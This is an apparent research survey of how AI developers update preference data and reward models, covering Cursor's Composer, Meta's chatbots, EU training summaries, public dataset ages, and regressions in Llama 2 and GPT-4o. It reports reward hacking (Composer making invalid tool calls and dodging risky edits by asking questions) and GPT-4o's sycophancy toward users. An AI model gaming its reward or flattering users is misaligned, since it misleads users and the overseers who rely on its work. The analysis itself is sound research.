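In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues apply a similar method to Composer, Cursor's coding agent. The reward comes from users' responses to the agent's work. As of March 2026, Cursor could release a new checkpoint every five hours, after testing it for regressions. In live tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

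Cursor's engineers write rules that turn users' reactions into rewards, and neither account describes a learned reward model that Cursor would have to retrain. The engineers change the rules when the model exploits them. For example, Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which the engineers fixed by modifying the reward.

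These methods need reactions to the current model's output, so Cursor has little use for old ones. The model retains what it learned earlier only in its weights. Although the reactions are always recent, the rules for interpreting them can become outdated. If programmers came to want more clarifying questions, an engineer might have to change the reward before the model could learn to ask them.

Meta has trained a reward model on live reactions from users of its Meta AI chatbot, who can attach a heart emoji to an answer (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The training set had a million examples, 10% of them with hearts. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. At that rate, collecting 100,000 different examples with hearts would take about 100 million messages.

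Policy training combined this reward with helpfulness and safety rewards based on annotators' comparisons. In a live test, a heart-reward weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%. The larger weight also lowered the helpfulness score more. When Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for the heart reward, the model began adding closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Hearts are also a poor guide to safety because people seldom give them to refusals, even justified ones.

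Han and colleagues don't give a schedule for retraining the heart model. They found a correlation of 0.95 between its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot and the live changes in hearts. This is weak evidence that the model will stay accurate for future versions, because they tested it on past releases, none of which Meta had trained directly to earn hearts.

Nie and colleagues give a fuller account of Meta's chat characters. The team produced 15 versions of the chat model from January 2024 to April 2025, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024. The four reward models in their comparison used data up to 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December 2024, so the cutoffs were 25 to 41 days apart.

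Nie and colleagues derived the main reward from annotators' comparisons. They also trained models to predict users' behaviour, but found the data noisy. They used only two of these predictions, whether a user would continue the chat and whether they would give a thumbs up, to select examples for fine-tuning.

Meta collected some new comparisons to correct particular faults. The reward model had favoured English answers to Hindi prompts, so the team gathered extra preference pairs and new fine-tuning data. Failures to answer in the right language fell from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set. The team also changed the annotation guidelines occasionally. After the twelfth version used too many emojis, they adjusted the guidelines and the training data for the next three versions. Of these accounts, this comes closest to describing supersession, but Nie and colleagues don't explain what they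 did with any older pairs that favoured emojis, if there were any.

A developer can improve a model by training it on prompts from recent conversations, even without collecting new preference data. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of one checkpoint, one on prompts from users of the latest model and the other on prompts from users of earlier versions. The copy trained on newer prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth.

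### Training summaries and transparency scores

Much of the public information about the leading models' training data is available because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its template a "common minimal baseline". Providers fill in sections on public datasets, private datasets, web crawling, user data, synthetic data and other sources. The template has no separate section for human judgments and no field for when people made them.

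Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that Anthropic used preference data during reinforcement learning. It also lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, bug reports, conversations that users allow Anthropic to use, and data from employees' use of internal models. It gives no separate dates for these sources, only the latest collection date for the training data as a whole, July 2026. Anthropic's web crawler ran until the same month, so that date could refer to new web pages rather than new feedback.

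OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, and material that OpenAI and its vendors created, but doesn't mention preference data. The latest collection date is 6 August 2026, but OpenAI's crawler data ends around May, so the newest material probably came from another source, such as users, vendors or other AI models. That material could include preference judgments. OpenAI applies the same summary to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so the dates in it may not show when the data for a later release was collected.

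In answer to one of the template's questions, Anthropic said it had trained on users' interactions with the model itself. OpenAI said it had not, but that it had trained on interactions with its other products. Both companies wrote their summaries around the time of release, when the public had hardly used either model. Anthropic may have counted its employees' use, in which case the companies differed more in how they read the question than in what they did.

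The template's figures for data size are too coarse to show whether a developer has refreshed its preference data. Both companies report more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Meta's whole collection of 1.4 million comparisons would be about 0.015% of 10 trillion tokens, so a developer could replace a collection that size without changing the figure it reports.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). By early December 2026, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that, by its preliminary analysis, needed a summary but didn't appear to have one.

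| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Tencent, Hy3 | C+ | C |
| MiniMax, M3 | C+ | C |
| ByteDance, Seed 2.0 Pro | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Most of the leading Chinese companies in the table have grades similar to those of their American competitors, and only DeepSeek's is clearly lower. The lists include no model from Alibaba or Moonshot, two other leading Chinese developers. The French company Pleias received higher grades, with an A+ on both measures for one summary. The grades cover training data of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to openness about preference judgments.

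The requirement seems to have made developers publish more. In March 2026, the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reported that only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. Earlier documents gave less detail. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises OpenAI and Google for describing the training data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 only very briefly.

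Broader measures of openness, however, have fallen. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and found training data among the subjects they disclosed least. Some of the fall may come from changes in the test, since the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored some companies for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

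Openness can also vary within one company. Meta published detailed accounts of preference collection for Llama 2 and Llama 3. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, however, it released no technical report for Llama 4. Meta later published the detailed account of its chat characters.

### Update schedules by developer

In the next table, "not disclosed" means that it is unclear from the account whether the developer collected new judgments. Developers less often state that they did not do something. For example, Bai and colleagues state that their weekly updates added no harmlessness comparisons.

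| Developer and model | Date of account | Source of judgments | Frequency | Old data kept? | Before or after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research assistant | 2022 | Crowdworkers | About weekly for five weeks | Yes | Before |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 2023 | Annotators | Weekly batches | Yes | Before |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 2024 | Annotators | Six rounds, interval not disclosed | Yes for the reward model; DPO used mainly new data | Before |
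| Google, Gemma 3 | 2025 | Human feedback, among other sources | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Before |
| Meta, Meta AI chatbot | 2025 | Users' heart reactions and annotators | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | After |
| Cursor, Tab | September 2025 | Users' acceptance of suggestions | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | No, each step uses new reactions | After |
| Meta, chat characters | March 2026 | Annotators, with users' behaviour for selecting examples | Every 25 to 41 days in late 2024 | Yes | Both |
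| Cursor, Composer | March 2026 | Users' responses | As often as every five hours | Little or none | After |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Preference data of unstated origin, and users' ratings | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Before; later updates not disclosed |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Users' interactions and vendors' data; preference data not mentioned | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Before; later updates not disclosed |

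In every case where a developer retrained a reward model and disclosed what it did with the old data, it kept that data. This fits the evidence from simulated retraining, where the rater's judgments never changed. The two products with the fastest updates discard old reactions and do not use a learned reward model.

### Norms that change through written documents

A developer can also try to change a norm by revising a written description of how the model should behave. Anthropic uses a constitution in training its Claude models, and in January 2026 it published a new one that replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. OpenAI has revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, several times since first publishing it in May 2024.

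A developer can train a model on such a document in several ways. An AI judge can compare pairs of answers against it to produce new preference labels. A model can write example answers that follow it, for supervised fine-tuning. The developer can also train the model on the document's text. None of these methods requires a person to compare answers, so a revised document doesn't show that the developer has collected new human preference data. The old human labels may remain in use and outweigh the AI judge's new ones.

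The date of a revision is also an unreliable guide to when a model changed. A developer may publish a rule before training any model on it, or write down a rule that its models already follow. To find out when the model changed, someone would have to test dated versions of it on cases where the old and new documents call for different behavior.

### Why a new version is weak evidence of new judgments

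Developers can improve a model in many ways without new preference data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 with gains in coding, computer use, long tasks, mathematics and science. Automatic checks can supply the reward for much of this work, for example by running the model's code or comparing its answer with a known solution.

A company that trains on live reactions can still base a new version on other data. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Cursor built Composer 2.5 by taking the open weights of Kimi 2.5, training them further on code, and then using reinforcement learning in a simulated environment.

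A difference in behaviour between models doesn't prove that a developer collected new human comparisons either. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model has a stronger preference for creative and narrative tasks than Opus 4.8. New human comparisons could cause a difference like this, but so could a revised constitution, a different base model or chance variation between training runs.

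New versions of a model can also learn from old judgments. Nie and colleagues included preference data from Llama 3.1 when they trained their chat characters. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so character models from 2025 may have learned partly from comparisons at least several months old. Conversely, Cursor can update Composer several times a day without giving it a new name.

The release of a new version is only weak evidence that a developer collected new judgments. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer collected some in the past six months. Suppose also that the developer had a 95% chance of releasing a new version in that time if it collected them, and an 85% chance if it didn't. Seeing a new version then raises the observer's estimate from 50% to only 53%.

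The dates and sizes of new batches would be much better evidence, especially if developers also reported the accuracy of the old and new reward models on each batch. The test labels need to be reliable, though. In an experiment by Nie and colleagues, three annotators judged every pair. Training a reward model on one randomly chosen label per pair raised its accuracy by only 1.2 points on test pairs that were also labelled with one random choice, but by 4.1 points on test pairs where all three annotators agreed. A developer who tested only on single labels could conclude that the new judgments had barely improved the model.

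## The age of public preference datasets used by open models

Researchers who build open models usually name their preference datasets, so readers can look up roughly how old the judgments are. Some of the judgments are at least four years old. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), which steers a language model by editing its internal representations, uses HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons Anthropic published in April 2022. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (November 2026) tunes a small Llama 3.2 model on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled in 2023.

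### Dating the judgments

The judgments in a preference dataset must have been made before the dataset was published and, if the judge was an AI model, after that model was released. *UltraFeedback* (2023) used GPT-4 as its judge, so its judgments date from between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and October 2023, when the dataset appeared. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe, used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and came out that November.

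Human judgments are harder to date. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) state in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that their annotation began in August 2024. The volunteer rankings in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) come from a project that began in 2022, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). For HH-RLHF and the original *HelpSteer* (2023), the only certainty is that the judgments were made before publication.

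Several later collections build on these sets. Skywork-80K, from the company Skywork AI, combines existing datasets. *RightDiff* (2026) uses it to train a reward model that explains its choices. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of fully open models and the preference pairs used to train them.

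In the table, an asterisk marks a set with a known publication date but no known collection dates.

| Dataset | Judgments made | Published | Judge | Size | Recent model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | By April 2022* | April 2022 | Crowdworkers | About 170,000 pairs | *Pref-CTRL*, April 2026 |
| OpenAssistant | 2022 to April 2023 | April 2023 | Over 13,000 volunteers | Over 10,000 branching conversations | *Olmo 3*, prompts only |
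| UltraFeedback | March to October 2023 | October 2023 | GPT-4 | About 340,000 pairs | Llama 3.2 1B, November 2026 |
| HelpSteer | By November 2023* | November 2023 | About 200 US annotators | 37,120 samples | — |
| Chatbot Arena vote log | May 2023 to August 2024 | Several releases | Website visitors | 1.26 million votes | None, as the log has no prompts or answers |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | By October 2024* | October 2024 | 3 to 5 annotators per pair | 9,125 pairs | Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B reward model |
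| Skywork-80K | By October 2024* | October 2024 | People and AI models | 80,000 pairs | *RightDiff*, November 2026 |
| Tulu 3 | August to November 2024 | November 2024 | GPT-4o | Pairs from 271,000 prompts | Tulu 3 8B |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | August 2024 to March 2025 | March 2025 | Over 6,400 annotators | 40,476 pairs | Nvidia's reward models, May 2025 |
| SynPref-40M | Various, with some labels revised by July 2025 | July 2025 | People and AI models | 40 million pairs | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
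| Olmo 3 Instruct pairs | April to December 2025 | December 2025 | GPT-4.1 for about half | About 260,000 pairs | Olmo 3 Instruct |

Work from 2026 also uses some newer human judgments. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (July 2026) trains reward models on PRISM (2024) and Community Alignment (2025). Every answer in Community Alignment came from Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, so those judgments were at most 19 months old when the paper came out.

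### From judgment to model release

The next table gives the gap for three models. The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has two entries because it uses two datasets of different ages.

| Model | Judgments | Model published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct | GPT-4.1, April 2025 or later | December 2025 | At most 8 months |
| Ordinal reward model, UltraFeedback part | March to October 2023 | February 2026 | 28 to 35 months |
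| Ordinal reward model, Skywork-80K part | By October 2024, publication date only | February 2026 | At least 16 months |
| *Pref-CTRL* | By April 2022, publication date only | April 2026 | At least 48 months |

Dataset names alone are misleading about the age of Olmo 3's preference data. Its sources include 22,303 prompts from UltraFeedback and 493 from OpenAssistant, both published in 2023, but the team generated new answers to those prompts and new preferences between those answers.

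### One chain of reuse

Old preference judgments stay in use mostly because new datasets include earlier ones. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, shared a base model or had very similar training data. They describe this as stagnation since September 2024. Their own dataset started from Skywork-80K and added Preference 700K, which merges eight older sources.

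A single question can travel a long way through such mixtures:

1. By April 2023, a ChatGPT user shares a conversation through ShareGPT, a site for publishing chats.
2. Nvidia takes the user's question for HelpSteer2, collects new answers to it and has annotators rate them. It publishes the set in June 2024.
3. Skywork AI includes HelpSteer2 in Skywork-80K, published in October 2024.
4. *RightDiff* draws training pairs from Skywork-80K in November 2026, and a Qwen3.5 model writes new explanations for them.

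If the pair passes every selection step, a reward model from November 2026 learns from a question at least 43 months old and a judgment at least 29 months old. Citations can make the labels look newer than they are. *RightDiff* cites Skywork-80K as a 2026 work, more than a year after the October 2024 release date that Wang and colleagues list.

The standard chat format for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into every prompt, so training software can attach a new date to old preference judgments. A developer who used this format in November 2026 to train on GPT-4's preferences from 2023 would be teaching the model that those preferences are the right ones for November 2026. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* describes replacing the date text with a fixed sentence so that the prompts wouldn't depend on the day of the run.

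### Cleaning without updating

Re-examining an old dataset doesn't necessarily bring its judgments up to date. *RightDiff* discards any new annotation in which Qwen3.5 disagrees with the existing label. This is a sensible way to remove careless annotations, but it can't replace an outdated judgment. Suppose a norm has changed and people have reversed their view on 100 pairs, and Qwen3.5's choices match the new view on 80 and the old view on 20. The filter removes the 80 and keeps the 20, so all the remaining evidence about that norm supports the old view.

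Liu and colleagues instead reverse some labels. They use a reward model trained on human-verified labels, along with other models, to decide which pairs to keep and which to flip. In a check, agreement was 92% with the flipped labels and 86% with the kept labels. Adding discarded pairs with new labels raised their best model's average score on seven tests from 85.8 to 88.6. This is good evidence for relabelling old pairs, though the original labels may have been wrong from the start rather than out of date.

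To save compute, the pipeline also keeps a pair without a new judgment when the current reward model is confident about it. A norm that the reward model learned firmly from old labels could therefore go unexamined.

### Preferences inherited from AI judges

An AI model's judgments reflect preferences it acquired earlier, in its own training, so the date of a label doesn't show how old the preference behind it is. This applies to GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to respond similarly, so a dataset it labels can pass on one company's style to models that were never trained on that company's feedback.

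New preference datasets can also reuse the judge's instructions from older ones. In 2023, UltraFeedback used GPT-4 to rate responses on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A year later, *Tulu 3* used GPT-4o to make new judgments on the same four criteria. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes this as a transfer of important decisions from data contributors to the judge model and whoever writes its prompt.

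The Olmo 3 team labeled about half of its Instruct preference pairs without a judge, using a method from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) that treats a larger model's answer as better than a smaller one's. The preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. The method was attractive partly because GPT-4o's annotations for Tulu 3 had cost about $10,000.

Under this rule, any habit that is stronger in the larger model counts as a preference. One such habit was writing longer answers. In a fifth of these pairs, the preferred answer was longer by at least 564 tokens, and the team limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn pairs. Another seems to have been agreeing with the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled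 after DPO. Training on the larger-versus-smaller pairs alone produced a higher rate than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone, so the model could learn flattery without anyone choosing flattering answers in 2025.

### Where age should matter

Much of this data, however, can't go out of date. A program that crashed in 2022 still crashes, and an explanation that was clear then is probably still clear. Code-Preference-Pairs, another of the sources for *RightDiff*, pairs working programs with copies that contain deliberate bugs, so its labels don't depend on taste. Liu and colleagues classify 74.8% of their pairs as objective and 73.8% as having low controversy.

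*Olmo 3* provides some experimental support. The team first tried to update the data used for OLMo 2 by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as judge and using newer models to write the answers. The average score on nine tests was 55.4, against 55.5 with the older data. Fresh judgments alone apparently did not improve mathematics or reasoning.

Although the average stayed the same, chat scores changed a lot. The AlpacaEval score rose from 35.2 to 47.5, while scores on a reasoning test and an instruction-following test each fell by about four points. An AI judge scores AlpacaEval and may share some of GPT-4.1's preferences, so the gain doesn't prove that people would prefer the newer model. But it does show that changing the data can greatly affect style.

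Objective labels can also go out of date, since factual answers such as the world's most populous country can change. Mathematics and reasoning make up less than 10% of the pairs in Liu and colleagues' collection, while information seeking accounts for 40.4% and coding for 32.7%. Some coding labels depend on conventions. Nvidia's annotators, for example, considered whether code followed established styles and had enough comments.

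Age should matter most for current facts and advice, for judgments about what a model should refuse, and for tone, length and deference to the user. Liu and colleagues rate 6.2% of their pairs as highly controversial, which would amount to about 2.5 million pairs in the full collection. HH-RLHF deserves particular caution because its harmlessness comparisons predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and Anthropic let crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as harmful. Anthropic's related red-teaming dataset "will remain as-is", according to the datasheet in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022).

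### Separating age from quality and size

A reward model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference could outperform one trained on HH-RLHF for several reasons other than the datasets' ages. For HH-RLHF, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that about 20 workers initially produced some 80% of the data, and that crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The crowdworkers also often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. HelpSteer3-Preference has thousands of annotators, several judgments per pair and answers from stronger models.

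*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) has the same difficulty when it compares how HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment treat agreement with the user. The three datasets differ in age, but also in their users, the claims those users make and the setting in which people judged the answers.

The Olmo 3 experiment doesn't isolate the effect of age, because it changed the judge and the answers together. Further tests suggest that contrast between the chosen and rejected answers mattered more than recency. When the team ensured that weaker models supplied some answers and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, the average score rose from 55.4 to 57.4. Older datasets may have an accidental advantage, because their bad answers are often plainly bad. Anthropic's equal-sized comparison of early and later data doesn't isolate age either, because the answers and the pool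 of crowdworkers also changed.

*Moral Change or Noise?* comes closest to isolating the effect of the data's age, because it tests each participant's model on that participant's later answers. But two weeks of choices about kidney patients provide little evidence about judgments of chatbots made four years ago.

A more direct test would have new human judges relabel the public pairs in HH-RLHF under the original instructions, as suggested earlier for simulated raters. The new judges might be more careful than the old ones, so the sample should include questions with fixed answers, such as arithmetic. If old and new labels differed much more on refusals and tone than on arithmetic, carelessness alone would be a poor explanation. A second panel of new judges would show how much people disagree about refusals and tone at any one time.

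## Two documented regressions, in Llama 2 and GPT-4o

Developers rarely explain in public why a model got worse after an update. Meta did so briefly when Llama 2 got worse at writing rhyming poems, and OpenAI did so at length after withdrawing an update in April 2025 that had made GPT-4o more flattering. People's preferences had not changed in either case. Readers still expected poems to rhyme, and OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery.

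### Rhyming in Llama 2

Meta trained the early versions of its chat model by rejection sampling. For each prompt, the latest model wrote several answers, the reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the next version on the best one. According to *Llama 2*, each new version started again from the base model. Meta chose V3's training answers only from V2's samples, not V1's.

V3 was better overall than earlier versions but worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta's researchers noticed this by examining the model's writing, and they give no rhyming score for any version. For later versions, they added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training set. They report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures for this either.

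A small bias in selection could cause such a loss. Suppose the first model rhymes in 50% of its poems, and the reward model gives more weight to other qualities, so each round of selection cuts the odds of a rhyme by 30%. If each new version is trained only on its predecessor's selected answers, the share of rhyming poems falls to 41%, 33% and then 26% over the next three versions. Training the last of these on equal numbers of selected answers from all three rounds would give 33% instead. Old answers slow the decline in this example but don't stop it, because the reward model still gives rhyme too little weight.

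Restoring the missing examples seemed to help, which suggests that their absence caused the loss. But Meta also collected more preference pairs and prompts and trained better reward models between versions, so something else may have contributed to the improvement. Meta didn't report a controlled test in which V3 was trained both with and without the older answers, and it called for more research into the causes of forgetting.

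Meta kept its old preference pairs throughout, yet the model still got worse at rhyming, so keeping old pairs isn't enough to preserve a skill. A reward model can only rank the answers it is given, so it can't reward good rhyming if none of them rhymes well. The regression may also have spread to Meta's smaller models, because Meta ran rejection sampling only on its 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller ones on that model's answers.

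### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released its GPT-4o update over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described better use of memory, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and subtle changes that made the model more proactive. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

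By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The problem may have begun before this update. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blaming "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". The previous update came out on 27 March. If that version was already too flattering, rolling back to it only partly fixed the problem.

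In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the regression to focusing too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it gave a more specific account. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

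A modest change in weights can have a large effect even when the main signal's scores stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the user-rating signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. With β at 0.1 and both answers equally likely at the start, the trained policy gives the frank answer 98% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second.

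Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward increases agreement with users' false beliefs. For a single prompt, the share of agreeing answers changes by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where p is the share before training, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and non-agreeing answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement rises whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) means that a model which almost never agrees with a false belief has little sycophancy for training to amplify.

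Comparing average rewards can therefore fail to show that optimisation will make agreement with the user more common. Suppose half the answers correct the user and all score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 90% of these score 0 while 10% score 5, for an average of 0.5. Weak optimisation, with β at 10, lowers the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 49%. Stronger optimisation, with β at 1, raises it to 85% because it heavily favours the few answers that score 5.

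Shapira and colleagues trace this kind of reward to bias in the judgments it learned from. In their experiments, such biases were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but Shapira and colleagues note that developers' accounts don't establish whether the problem arises in learning the reward or in optimising the policy against it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of the update with and without the user-rating signal. Meta's experiment with heart reactions varied the weight on that reward, so it is more direct evidence that user approval can distort a model.

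### What the tests missed

The offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in live trials seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

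The live trial had much the same weakness as the new reward. If people like flattery in the moment, a flattering model will get more thumbs-up ratings both in training and in a trial that counts them. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on users' immediate approval or a prewritten test.

### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and live tests, and plan an opt-in "alpha" phase for some models. It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. In its earlier account, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, offer a choice of default personalities, and seek broader public input into how ChatGPT behaves.

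For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI graded answers for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an offline sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main chat model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early live tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The card doesn't make clear whether the grader used in training also produced the test results. If it did, reward hacking could account for part of these large improvements.

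OpenAI then worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve its models' responses to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the resulting October update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. A September 2025 revision of the Model Spec drew on public input.

The promise to block launches is harder to assess. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI introduced these tests alongside other safeguards for a model with dangerous hacking abilities, and its published alignment results focus more on security boundaries and unauthorised actions than on flattery.

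In August 2026, OpenAI released new default models for ChatGPT despite a warning sign in its own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable messages in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1% with the updated GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant regression. OpenAI went ahead after seeing no increase in undesirable responses in live experiments. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI gave live results more weight than a warning, but this time it was checking for harmful responses, which is better evidence than whether users liked the model. The new score was also higher than the 83.9% for the original GPT-5.5 Instant, released three months earlier. The document includes tests for emotional reliance but no separate test for sycophancy.

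OpenAI's communication about updates has improved unevenly. System cards now compare successive updates and report regressions. Some release notes, such as one for voice mode in June 2025, list known limitations, but many notes on later style changes don't. The release note for a GPT-5.5 Instant update on 28 May 2026 described easier reading and fewer bullet points. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes an OpenAI research lead who said the update also improved on sycophancy, which the note omits. The release notes up to August 2026 don't mention an alpha phase for ChatGPT models, though OpenAI could have run one without listing it.

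### Goblins from a personality reward

One of the personalities OpenAI added, "Nerdy", led to a third case with a documented cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept using goblins and similar creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The Nerdy personality later accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

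OpenAI found that in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Although the reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, the use of creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also found many such words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and thinks that reusing model-written answers helped spread their use.

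OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to its coding tool, Codex. The evidence for the cause is better than in the other two cases, because OpenAI compared rewards for answers to the same task and tracked the words during training. But it didn't report retraining a model without the reward to confirm the effect.

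The goblin habit was new rather than the loss of an old preference, but it complicates the lesson from Llama 2, because reusing old answers can preserve a verbal tic as well as a skill that people want.

### Which remedies would have helped

Replay suits the Llama 2 problem best, if the old answers contain good rhymes. For GPT-4o, adding old preference pairs to the main reward model would have done little if that model already favoured frank answers but had too little influence. In that case, OpenAI needed to restore the model's weight or add a reward against sycophancy, as it later did for GPT-5. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above its level before training. In the example with a flattering answer 0.2 points ahead, the penalty is 0.2 points, which makes the two answers equally likely again. That wouldn't be enough if the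 starting model already flattered people too often.

A stronger KL penalty could have softened the GPT-4o change. In the same example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers the flattering answer's share from 88% to 55%. A stronger penalty would also have held back the improvements OpenAI wanted. Llama 2's V3 was trained without a KL penalty, which Meta introduced only when it later added PPO. A penalty for moving away from V2 would have kept rhyming at V2's level, without restoring anything V2 had already lost. A penalty measured from an earlier version might have protected more of the ability, but slowed progress elsewhere.

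Fixed tests of old norms could have exposed both problems before release. Meta could have given every version the same requests for rhyming poems, and OpenAI could have tested whether each update agreed with users who were plainly wrong. Such tests are easy to run, but someone has to think of them first. Sycophancy was easier to anticipate than the loss of rhyme because OpenAI had already discussed it. Hands-on testing can still find losses that nobody anticipated, and the developer can then add checks for them to the fixed tests.

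### How common such losses are

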